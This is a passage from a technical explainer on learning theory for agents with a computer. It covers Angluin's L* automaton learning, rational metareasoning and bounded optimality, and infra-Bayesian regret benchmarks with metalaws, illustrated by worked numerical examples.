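The agent starts with one known state, that of the program "true". After the first step, identity(true) has the same row as "true" and may be in the same state, but not(true) has a different row and must be in a new one. The agent therefore runs the two programs that add one operation to not(true). Both of their rows match known states, so the table is now "closed", which means that one more operation never leads outside the states already found. The agent can now build an automaton with two states, in which "not" switches between the states and "identity" leaves the state unchanged. This automaton is correct, so no counterexample exists, and the agent can predict infinitely many programs after running five.

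Columns become important when states look alike at first. The University of Oxford lecture notes *DFA learning* use a counting problem that we can restate in terms of programs. Each program starts at 0, applies "identity" or "add 1" any number of times, and outputs "yes" if the total leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Programs with at most one operation all output "no", so the agent proposes a one-state automaton that always outputs "no". The counterexample could be the program that adds 1 three times.

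Angluin's rule is to add the counterexample and all its beginnings to the table as rows. Now the programs with no additions and with two additions both have the entry "no", but one more addition changes only the latter to "yes". *Learning a DFA*, a set of course notes, calls a table "consistent" if rows that are equal remain equal after any further operation. This one is not, so the agent adds "one more addition" as a column. The same problem then arises between no additions and one addition, which leads it to add "two more additions":

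| Additions so far | No more | One more | Two more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no |

All four rows differ, a fourth addition leads back to the first row, and the agent has found the correct automaton with four states.

The agent needs a manageable number of runs. If the smallest correct automaton has m states and k operations, and the longest counterexample has n symbols, a version of L* needs at most m²(1 + k) + m·log n runs, according to the University of Oxford's analysis. With 100 states, two operations and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, that is about 31,000 runs. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the agent makes fewer than 100 wrong proposals in this example.

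The algorithm needs both kinds of question. According to the University of Warsaw's lecture on L*, runs alone can never identify the automaton, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of results. Even if the learner knows the number of states, it may need far too many runs. For example, an automaton that outputs "yes" only for the 40-bit password of Kosoy's terminal has just 42 states, but the learner may have to try almost every 40-bit string to find the password. Counterexamples alone are enough in principle, because the learner can propose every automaton in turn. But Angluin later proved that no algorithm using only counterexamples can identify every automaton in polynomial time.

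### Random tests instead of counterexamples

A computer can run programs for the agent, but it can't directly answer requests for counterexamples, because no finite number of runs can confirm a proposal about infinitely many programs. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compares learning from such requests with PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a weaker goal that random tests are enough to achieve. A PAC learner aims to be wrong on at most a small fraction ε of inputs from some distribution, and accepts a small probability δ of failing.

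Suppose the agent has already rejected i proposals. It tests the next one on

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + (i + 1) ln 2)

random inputs, rounded up. Any error serves as a counterexample, and if there are none the agent accepts the proposal. A proposal that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes q tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). For the number of tests in the formula, this is δ/2^(i+1). These probabilities add up to at most δ over all the proposals the agent could ever make, so the chance that it ever accepts a bad one is at most δ.

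For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs 369 tests, the tenth 993 and the hundredth 7,232. Learning an automaton with 100 states therefore takes at most about 380,000 tests altogether, or just over six minutes if each program runs in a millisecond.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy suggests this replacement and a second one, for an agent that must answer a series of questions about programs and later learns the correct answers. The agent can answer according to its current proposal and treat each mistake as a counterexample. If an automaton with 100 states gives the correct answers, the agent makes fewer than 100 mistakes. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the questions, whereas the guarantee from random testing holds only for questions from the distribution the agent tested.

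That limitation can be serious. In the password example, an agent that tests random 40-bit strings will almost certainly accept the proposal that the output is always "no". The proposal is wrong for only one string in a trillion, but the agent's reward may depend on that string. Random tests also can't include programs that are too slow to run.

### Why it matters who chooses the examples

L* is fast partly because the learner chooses the inputs. If someone else chooses them and the learner sees only a list of inputs and outputs, the problem is believed to be much harder. Angluin and E. Mark Gold showed that finding the smallest automaton that fits such a list is NP-hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm can even predict new examples well in general, whatever kind of hypothesis it uses.

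The table in L* suggests why it matters that an agent can choose which programs to run. To find out whether two beginnings lead to the same state, the agent compares them with the same continuation, which takes two runs if it writes the programs itself. In a list of 1,000 random 40-bit strings, the chance that any two share their last 35 bits is about one in 70,000. Such a list therefore contains almost no direct comparisons, and the learner has to infer the states from indirect evidence.

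The computer lets an agent choose its examples only when the question is about programs whose code the agent can write. It does not provide answers about the unknown environment. Suppose the outputs of P1, the slow program in Kosoy's example, follow a ten-state automaton that reads the digits of the displayed number. If P1 accepts numbers of any length, the agent can use L* to find a fast equivalent. It needs at most about 1,160 runs to fill in the table and 6,800 random tests for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which take about eight weeks at ten minutes per run. Because the agent constructs the automaton from the table, it avoids the hopeless search through all candidates for P2.

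Now suppose the agent doesn't have P1. The same ten-state rule determines the results, but the agent only sees the gambling machine display one number a day and learns which lever paid. There are about 10^103 automata of this size, so roughly 340 days of results contain enough information to identify the right one. But the agent can't choose the numbers, so it can't use L*, even though it has a computer. Heuristic methods sometimes find an automaton this small from examples, but no known method remains fast in general as the number of states grows. The agent would do better if it could reset the machine and enter its own numbers, but whether it can do this depends on the machine, not on the agent's computer.

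So the polynomial guarantees of L* apply to what the agent learns about mathematics, such as the hypothesis M that P1 and P2 are equivalent, but not to H1, the hypothesis that P1 predicts the lever. Kosoy hopes to extend the benefit to planning by having the agent ask questions about simulations of the worlds it considers possible.

### What remains open for string machines

L* works for ordinary automata, and versions of it exist for tree automata, where the continuations are programs with a gap. For string machines, most of the corresponding theory is missing. The number of runs L* needs grows with the number of states, so for the string that repeats every 20 symbols the agent would have to distinguish two million states, although 20 small boxes describe the same rule. Kosoy wants a method whose number of questions grows with the length of the description instead, and lists finding one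 as an open problem. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no such method can be fast for all string machines, because those assumptions rule out fast learning even for some combinations of small automata.

It is also unclear which facts about programs string machines can express. Cataltepe and Kosoy conjecture, with a sketched proof, that finite-state machines that don't build other machines can recognize only the same patterns as ordinary automata. If so, these machines would describe some patterns more briefly but could not represent any new ones. Machines that build others can represent more, as the palindrome test shows, but nobody has determined how much more. There is also no measure yet of description length for these machines that limits their running time, so an agent that preferred short descriptions could choose a hypothesis that takes too long to run.

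Agents with credal sets need the versions with probabilities or with Murphy, which the results on running time do not yet cover. The mathematician David Jaz Myers pointed out an error in Kosoy's original sketch of how to connect such machines. Kosoy thinks some change to the framework would probably fix it.

L* also assumes that some automaton predicts every output correctly, but no automaton can do this for all programs. If the agent applied L* to all programs directly, it would keep finding counterexamples and adding states forever. The agent can avoid this by asking a narrower question that an automaton can answer, such as whether the result of an arithmetic expression is odd, but then it has to know which questions to ask. A learner of credal sets would instead have to discover which features of the outputs are regular and which to leave to Murphy. Kosoy expects this to be feasible when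 each hypothesis is a small automaton with credal sets in its table and meets some further assumptions, but she has not yet specified those assumptions or proved the result.

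## Deciding which computation is worth running

An agent with a computer has to decide which programs to run, in what order, and when to stop and act. *Rational metareasoning* is the theory of making these decisions by weighing how much each computation would improve the agent's choice of action against the time and other resources it would use.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson applied the theory of information value to computation and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Good later coined the term "type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. In the 1980s Eric Horvitz worked on flexible algorithms, whose answers improve the longer they run, so that an agent can trade accuracy against time. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated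 each computation as an action with an uncertain result and used this model to control a program's search in Othello. Their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991) sets out the theory.

### The value of a computation

For an agent that will act as soon as it sees the result, the *value of a computation* is

expected value of the best action after seeing the result − value of the best action now − cost.

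Suppose a safe action pays 0.5, and a risky one pays 1 if program P outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. The agent assigns probability 0.4 to P outputting 1, so without running P it would take the safe action. If it runs P, it can take the risky action when the output is 1 and the safe action otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Running P therefore raises the expected reward by 0.2, minus any penalty for the computation.

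Leaving aside the resources it uses, a computation never has negative value, because the agent can always ignore the result. Its value is zero if no result would change the agent's action. For example, if the safe action gave a reward of 1, running P would be useless however unsure the agent was about its output.

The calculation relies on the agent's own probabilities, which may be inaccurate. If the agent assigned only a 0.01 probability to P outputting 1, running P would seem to be worth 0.005. If running P cost 0.01, the agent would never run it, and so would never discover its mistake if P does output 1.

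Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* that the simpler rule of running whichever program provides the most information can be arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose the agent has to guess the outputs of two programs, X and W. X outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a wrong guess costs one cent. W outputs 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and a wrong guess costs a dollar. Running X provides one bit of information and saves half a cent on average. Running W provides only 0.47 bits but saves ten cents on average, 20 times as much.

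However, a computation that provides very little information has limited value. If a mistake costs at most L and the computation provides I nats of information about everything that affects the loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits), Tuisov shows that the computation's value before costs is at most L·√(I/2). For example, if a mistake costs at most one dollar, a computation that provides 0.0002 nats is worth at most one cent. Like the formula above, this bound assumes that the agent acts immediately after seeing the result.

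### Why one step at a time is not enough

Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0.6, and the risky one gives 1 if two programs have different outputs and 0 if they have the same output. Each program outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The risky action has an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent prefers the safe one. Running either program alone is worth 0, because the other program is still equally likely to match or differ, and the agent still prefers the safe action. But if the agent runs both programs, it learns which action is better, and its expected reward rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Together, the two runs are worth 0.2 minus the penalty for running them.

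A *myopic* agent runs a program only if that run alone is worthwhile, so it never starts here. It would also fail in Kosoy's example, where the agent needs about 20,000 runs of the slow program P1 to identify its fast equivalent P2. The first run barely improves the agent's next guess, so a myopic agent would not make it.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule recommends computing, the best policy also computes, but the myopic rule may stop too early. They also prove that if the myopic rule would stop now, and would also stop after every possible series of further results, then the best policy stops too. The example with two programs does not meet this condition, because after one program has run, running the other is worth 0.2.

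### Metalevel decision processes

An agent can plan several computations ahead by treating its own deliberation as a Markov decision process. In this *metalevel decision process*, the states are the agent's possible beliefs, and the actions are to run a computation or to stop. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines the process by these beliefs and computations, the probability that a computation leads from one belief to another, and the rewards. Each computation has a negative reward, and stopping earns the expected reward of the best action under the agent's current beliefs.

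The value of a belief is the larger of two numbers. One is the expected reward of acting now. The other is the expected value of the next belief minus the cost of the computation, for the best computation available. The agent can work backward from the end, where nothing remains to compute. If each run costs 0.05, the example with two programs works out as follows:

| Programs already run | Value of acting now | Value of running another | Best choice |
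|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 on average | None left | Act |
| One | 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 | Run the other |
| None | 0.6 | 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 | Run one |

The agent should run both programs, for a net gain of 0.1. If each run cost 0.15, it should run neither. But if it got one of the outputs for free, it should run the other program, since 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, which is more than 0.6.

The best next computation can also depend on earlier results. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of a robot that can dig for metal at one of three sites. Not digging is worth 1, and digging and finding nothing is worth 0.

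| Site | Metal | Probability | Reward if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| B | Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

The tests at B and C are always right, and the test at A is wrong one time in fifteen. With five units of time, the robot should test B first. If it finds silver there, only gold would be better, so it should test A next. Otherwise it should test C. This plan has an expected reward of about 2.28, compared with 1.5 for digging at B without testing. The tests could just as well be computations. But in Bayesian quadrature with a fixed Gaussian prior, an agent can choose all its evaluation points in advance.

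A metalevel decision process requires a probability for every possible result of every computation. Kosoy's agent doesn't start with these probabilities because it still has to learn how programs behave. Tuisov also restricts his version to computations that matter only through their effect on one final decision. Kosoy's agent alternates between thinking and acting, and what it learns from running P1 can improve thousands of later decisions.

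### Simulations and bandit problems

Many game-playing programs use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which evaluates a move by simulating games that continue from it. Since 2006, UCT has been a popular method for choosing which moves to simulate. Its rule comes from *bandit problems*, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payout rates. UCT favors moves that have done well in simulations so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.

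Hay and colleagues argue that choosing which simulations to run is not a bandit problem. A gambler loses money every time she pulls a bad lever, but simulating a bad move usually takes no more computing time than simulating a good one. A bandit rule therefore too rarely simulates moves that look poor. It also doesn't specify when to stop, because bandit theory assumes that the gambler keeps playing.

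Choosing computations also differs mathematically from choosing levers. In a standard class of bandit problems, the gambler can give each lever a score that depends only on its own record, and playing the lever with the highest score is optimal. Hay and colleagues show that no such score exists in general for computations. In their example, a volatile action is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and a steady one is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probabilities. Learning either action's value subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. The agent also has a third action, whose value it already knows. If the third action is worth 0, the agent should examine the volatile action first, which gives an expected total of 1.05, compared with 1.0125 for starting with the steady one. If the third action is worth 1, it should start with the steady action, which gives 1.2, compared with 1.1375 for starting with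 the volatile one. The agent has the same information about the volatile and steady actions in both cases, so no score based on that information alone could rank them correctly both times.

The average number of computations an agent should run has a provable upper limit. If each computation reduces the agent's utility by c, the best policy runs at most V/c computations on average, where V is how much utility the agent would gain from knowing the value of every action. If V is 0.2 and c is 0.01, the limit is 20.

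The number of simulations an agent actually runs may have no limit. Suppose one action is worth 0.5, and another succeeds either one time in three or two times in three. The agent can simulate the uncertain action and see whether it succeeds or fails. If simulations use few enough resources, the agent should continue for as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. A long run of this kind is very unlikely, but any length is possible. The agent may therefore use more resources on the decision than the decision is worth and still be right to continue, because it can't recover what it has already used.

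If the success rate is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 for c = 0.001. Working out that policy takes on the order of 1/c² steps, or about a million, so it is worthwhile only if each simulation takes a lot of computation or the decision is very important.

As a compromise, Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of future computations as long as they all concern the same action. It would solve the two-program example, since both outputs concern the risky action. In tests with 25 possible actions, its regret, including a penalty for computation, was much lower than that of the myopic rule and two versions of a bandit rule.

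For the board game Go, researchers had no prior over the values of moves, so they used upper bounds on the value of further simulations. They modified the program Pachi to use these bounds when choosing which of its own next moves to simulate, and kept UCT for the rest of the tree. The modified program also stopped early when further simulations seemed to be worth too little, and saved the unused ones for later moves. On a 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games against the UCT version. Each setting had 1,000 games, so this is much more than luck would explain. The advantage was smaller with far fewer or far more simulations. The experiment changed both how the program chose simulations and when it stopped, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

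UCT may still be a reasonable approximation. Tuisov derives it from the value of computation in several steps, including treating each position in the tree as a separate choice and replacing the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate. UCT takes little computation, but it ignores how much the choice of the actual move matters.

### The regress objection

Deciding what to compute is itself a computation. If the agent has to decide whether that computation is worth running, it needs another, and so on without end.

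*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) shows that the problem arises even when an agent has only one planning algorithm. At each moment, the agent, such as a Mars rover in the path of a sandstorm, can run the algorithm for another step or take the action that the algorithm currently recommends, while the world keeps changing. Finding the best policy for when to think is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to the end. However, the only general method Lin gives for finding that policy may require running the planner to the end, which the agent wanted to avoid. Because the method takes longer than planning, the agent would also have to decide how much time to spend on it.

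Choosing between different computations can be harder still. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding the best first test is NP-hard even if each option has at most one test with two possible results, and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1. If the agent can choose between several tests to learn the state of the world, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder. The robot with three sites can compare every plan, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of sites.

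These results concern the worst case, and some problems are much easier. Conitzer and Sandholm also study an agent that divides its time between several flexible algorithms and knows in advance how quickly each will improve. This problem is NP-complete in general, but it can be solved in polynomial time if every algorithm has diminishing returns, since the agent can then give each unit of time to the algorithm that is improving fastest.

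One reply to the regress is to use a simple fixed rule without reasoning further about it. Lin's agent assumes that it will stop thinking after the current step, estimates how much that step would improve its plan, and repeats the estimate at the next step. This myopic rule did well in experiments, especially where better control of thinking could help most. The planner maintained upper and lower limits on the quality of its plan, which gave the agent some basis for predicting the benefit of one more step. A rule like this would still fail in the example with two programs.

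An agent can also learn a policy for choosing computations, as in *Learning to select computations* (2017), which does this for metalevel decision processes. Most of the computation happens during training, so the trained policy can choose quickly. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), reinforcement learners can save computation by delaying their next decision. They learn when to delay the same way they learn any other action. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a training method that rewards a language model for how much its reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for length. Models trained this way reason longer on harder problems. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports better results from language-model agents that have a separate step for choosing what to work on next.

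Learning suits Kosoy's design because her agent can use free time to practice. But the learned policy may do badly on problems unlike those it trained on, and the designer still has to decide how much training is worthwhile.

### Judging the whole program

The third reply is *bounded optimality*, which applies the standard of rationality to the agent's whole program. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that Good's type II rationality, as they read it, leaves out the cost of metareasoning. A type II chess player examines the best possible series of positions before each move, but the time spent finding that series doesn't count against its clock.

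A program is bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine has a higher expected utility in the agent's environment. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, and at least one must score best under tournament rules. Any time that program spends on metareasoning, or choosing what to compute, comes off its clock. A program that spent too long on metareasoning would score worse than one that spent less, so the best program doesn't need a further level of reasoning to set the right amount.

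Russell and Subramanian work this out for a machine that runs a fixed series of decision procedures and, when time runs out, takes the action recommended by the best one it has completed. Suppose it has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-earning procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, running only the 7-second procedure earns 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one earns 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, which is the highest possible. The designer works out the series once, and the agent does no metareasoning.

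There is also a proven guarantee for an agent that learns its procedures from experience. Suppose each learned procedure scores at most 0.02 below the best one with the same running time, and the agent's estimates of these scores are off by at most 0.01. The program it builds from them then scores at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 below the bounded-optimal program. For some classes of procedures, the number of training episodes needed to reach a given accuracy grows only polynomially, even if no procedure in the class is always right (the nonrealizable case). This is close to a regret bound for an agent with limited computing power. However, every episode starts afresh, so the environment has no traps, and nothing the agent computes in one episode helps it in the next.

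An agent that doesn't know how long it has can do nearly as well as one that does by repeatedly doubling its time limit. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds and so on. The program for a deadline of T seconds finishes within 2T seconds of the start, because the earlier programs together take less than T. On a machine four times as fast, it finishes within T/2. If time runs out between T/2 and T, the agent therefore already has the answer from a program designed for a longer deadline. Russell and Subramanian use this argument to show that an agent that doesn't know its deadline needs a machine at most four times as fast to match one that does, provided that it gets a signal when time is up.

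Bounded optimality defines the best program but gives no general way to find it. *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives* (Orton, 2023) explains why a general method is unlikely any time soon. A theory that identified the best program for factoring large integers on a given machine would have to settle how quickly computers can factor, which nobody knows. Researchers therefore tend to study narrower problems, or prove results about computing time without identifying the best program.

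Two recent papers take the latter approach. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that policies with more computing time do arbitrarily better on some tasks than policies with less. A policy with too little computing time can match the best policy on every training task but fail on tasks that take more steps.

*Looped Actor* (2026) compares policies that always compute for the same length of time with adaptive policies, which can stop early. The proof constructs a task with many easy states and a few rare, hard ones. For each policy, one of the hard states contains the policy's own code, and every optimal policy needs more than n² steps to handle its own state of length n. An optimal policy with a fixed running time must therefore run for that long on every state of length n, which is over a million steps when n is 1,000. An adaptive policy can answer the easy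 states quickly, and the hard states are so rare that they add at most one step to its average running time. This supports Kosoy's objection to allocating computing time in advance. But the hard states are as contrived as the programs that contradict an agent's own predictions, so the proof doesn't show how much time an adaptive agent would save on ordinary tasks.

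## Which regret bound to ask for

A regret bound compares an agent with the best policy in some class, so its strength depends on which policies the class includes. For an agent with a computer, it matters whether the comparison policy may also use the computer and whether it already knows every program's output. Kosoy has described three versions of the comparison and argues for the middle one.

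### Laws and metalaws

In infra-Bayesianism, a *law* is a hypothesis about the outside world. It assigns to each policy a credal set of distributions over histories, and Murphy picks the distribution that is worst for the agent.

A policy's *guarantee* is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its credal set. An agent's regret against a law is the highest guarantee any policy has under that law, minus the guarantee of the agent's own policy.

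A *metalaw*, written Λ, does the same for an agent with a computer. It assigns each policy a credal set of joint distributions over counterpossibles and histories, where the history includes the agent's exchanges with the computer. A metalaw can therefore connect program outputs to events in the world. Kosoy's hypothesis H1, that the slow program P1 outputs the paying lever, is such a metalaw.

Kosoy gives two ways to reduce a metalaw to an ordinary law about the outside world:

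- Λ? drops the information about programs. It keeps only the outside part of each history, and the policies it covers act only in the outside world.
- Λ! assumes that every output is known. It takes the distributions in the credal set that give the actual outputs the highest probability, conditions them on those outputs, and then keeps only the outside part.

### A lock with three benchmarks

Suppose a lock displays a new number every morning, and the code that opens it is the 10-bit output of a program P on that number. The agent has one try. Its reward is 1 for opening the lock, 0 for entering a wrong code, and 0.3 for walking away. Each run of P takes time, which reduces the reward by 0.05. Under the metalaw, the code always equals P's output and the computer always reports outputs correctly, but Murphy chooses the output.

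Without the computer, a policy can only guess the code. Murphy knows the policy and can choose a code it rarely tries, so its best guess is a random one, which succeeds one time in 1,024. Walking away is better, so the benchmark for Λ? is 0.3. Under Λ, a policy can run P and enter the result, which earns 0.95 whatever Murphy chooses. Under Λ!, the outputs are fixed at their actual values, so Murphy has no choice, and a policy that enters the correct code every morning without running anything earns 1.

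Now suppose P needs 2^100 steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. No run will finish, so the best guarantee under Λ falls to 0.3. The benchmark for Λ! is still 1, because it doesn't depend on how long the outputs take to compute.

| Benchmark | The agent is compared with a policy that | Fast P | P with 2^100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Λ? | cannot use the computer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
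| Λ | can use the computer | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Λ! | knows every output | 1 | 1 |

Over 1,000 mornings, an agent that always walks away earns 300. It has no regret against Λ?, even if P is fast and the agent could have earned 950. This is why Kosoy considers low regret against Λ? much too weak a requirement.

An agent that runs the fast program every morning has no regret against Λ, but its regret against Λ! is 50 and growing. If P is slow, regret against Λ! grows by 0.7 every morning for any agent without a shortcut to P's outputs. Kosoy says learning Λ! is typically infeasible, and requiring it leads back to agents like AIXI.

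The benchmark for Λ depends on what the computer can do and which facts about programs the metalaw contains. It would equal the benchmark for Λ! if runs took no time or resources, and the benchmark for Λ? if no useful run could finish. Suppose the slow program P has a fast equivalent, P2. A metalaw that includes this equivalence has a benchmark of 0.95, because a policy can run P2 instead. If that metalaw is in the agent's hypothesis class, a regret bound for the class requires the agent to learn the equivalence. The bound would then express Kosoy's earlier desideratum that an agent should learn to exploit mathematical and physical hypotheses together.

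Kosoy thinks that bounds against metalaws strike the right balance between strength and feasibility. She notes that one could in principle restate them as ordinary infra-Bayesian bounds by using a more general kind of law. But those laws would have such a peculiar form that nobody would think of them without starting from metacognitive agents. Her argument is for aiming at these bounds, and does not show that an agent can meet them.

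### Bounds for agents without a computer

The proved infra-Bayesian bounds concern ordinary laws. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, by David Matolcsi, reports one of Kosoy's more general results. It covers laws with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does, so there are no traps. For any class of such laws, some family of policies has an average regret that shrinks to zero as the agent plans further ahead, but the result does not specify how fast.

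*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves a regret rate for a simpler problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and each action has a fixed but unknown credal set of outcomes. In one example, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day. It has to learn the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema, which is constant. The split between the two depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves, so it is left to Murphy.

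Her learning algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data. It selects the one with the highest guarantee and repeats that hypothesis's best action until it has enough data to narrow the set substantially. Over N rounds, its regret grows at most in proportion to √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so playing 100 times as many rounds lowers the limit on average regret per round by a factor of about ten. If the gap between hypotheses that recommend different actions is clear enough, regret grows only logarithmically.

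The bound applies when each hypothesis consists of linear equations about the average outcome, such as "the two kinds of trip add up to 5,000". Inequalities can be much harder to learn. Kosoy analyzed a family of problems that approaches the case where each hypothesis is a single inequality. With 21 dimensions, regret in that limit grows at least as fast as N^0.9. The restriction to equations is serious because partial knowledge often consists of inequalities.

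Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, developed a more general theory in which Murphy can change the distribution from round to round and respond to everything that has happened so far. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best guarantee, as above. In adversarial problems, regret is usually measured against the best single action in hindsight, but for some decision problems with several steps, this regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

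If several hypotheses are true of the same world, a low-regret agent's average reward will approach or exceed the highest guarantee among them.

Appel and Kosoy make predictions with a market, an idea they trace partly to logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's predictions when they conflict with the hypothesis. The algorithm chooses the predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The predictions can't keep conflicting with a true hypothesis, because its bettor would eventually own more than all the wealth in the market.

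Unlike the guarantees for logical inductors, this argument gives an explicit bound. With n hypotheses and failure probability δ, the total error relative to a true hypothesis is at most ln(2n/δ). Each round's error is a squared distance that ranges from 0 to 1. For 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 12.2, however many rounds there are. An extra bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards, which keeps the agent from being too optimistic. A second algorithm then chooses actions that either earn a high reward or provide information.

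For problems like the traffic lights, the resulting regret again grows as √N, but in proportion to the number of unknown parameters instead of its square. They also study repeated episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, where Murphy partly controls what happens next. Over T episodes, regret is at most about

H·√(S³AT),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). For 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, the new bound is about 632√T. In this setting an agent can't lose more than 1 per episode anyway, so the bound becomes informative only after about 400,000 episodes, even for such a small problem.

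Neither work limits the agent's computing time. Kosoy writes that her analysis "ignored computational complexity", and Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their algorithm for episodes is inefficient. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in that setting. A known algorithm achieves this regret if the agent can see its opponent's moves, but here the agent cannot see which distribution Murphy chose.

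### Could these bounds cover a computer?

Neither work includes a computer for the agent to query, but one could try to fit the lock into the second setting by treating the computer as part of the environment. Each morning would be a two-step episode, with one step to run P and one to enter the code. The state would record P's output, so there would be about 1,026 states and as many actions.

The bound would then become informative only after about four trillion mornings. It is weak because it must cover every decision problem of that size, including those in which the computer's answers have nothing to do with the code. A smaller class of hypotheses, designed for computers, might have a far better bound.

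A more basic problem is that Murphy can choose differently in each episode. The agent therefore could not rely on P always returning the same output for the same input, or apply what it learned from last night's run to this morning's decision. Metalaws can express these connections because they include a single counterpossible that stays fixed throughout the agent's history.

### The first implementation

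In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It has no computer to query and handles only problems in which its actions don't change the state of the world. It represents each set of possible distributions by its corners, which is enough to find the worst case. When they gave it a single distribution, so that Murphy had nothing to choose between, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

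In one experiment, the first of two levers paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every pull. The agent always chose the second lever, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of Bayesian agents that were certain of one pair of probabilities. But Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have chosen the same lever, so the result shows only that some priors are bad.

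The agent was also tested on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent made the best choice at every level of accuracy. This confirms that the program can handle laws in which the outcome depends on the agent's policy, but the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

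The most informative experiment had one lever that paid 70% of the time and one that paid 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also occasionally lost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considered both safe and risky worlds possible, without assigning them probabilities. The Bayesian agents below always chose the lever with the higher expected reward:

| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
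|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior in mostly risky worlds, and far better than one with a very wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 99 times that of the Bayesian agent, which equals the loss from pulling the worse lever 99 times at 0.4 per pull. Aryal and colleagues also report that their regret bounds are still linear, which allows the agent to keep losing at the same rate forever. The implementation therefore doesn't yet have the √N guarantees from the theory.

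### Matolcsi's criticism

Matolcsi considers the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", although he thinks the theory may be a step forward. He mainly objects that low regret limits how much reward an agent loses against Murphy, but does not ensure sensible behavior in a less adversarial world.

In one of his examples, with illustrative numbers, a screen shows 0 or 1 at every turn. The agent loses 10 points whenever a 1 appears, whatever it does, and loses another point each time it presses a useless button. Its policy is to press the button as long as the screen alternates between 0 and 1, and to stop for good once the pattern breaks. Its hypotheses limit how likely a 1 is at each turn and leave the rest to Murphy.

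This policy is bad, but it has low regret under all of these hypotheses. If Murphy can show a 1 whenever it wants, alternating would give up 5 points per turn to gain 1, so Murphy does better by always showing a 1. If Murphy can't, a long alternating pattern is extremely unlikely. But if the agent is in a world where the screen simply alternates, it will press the button forever.

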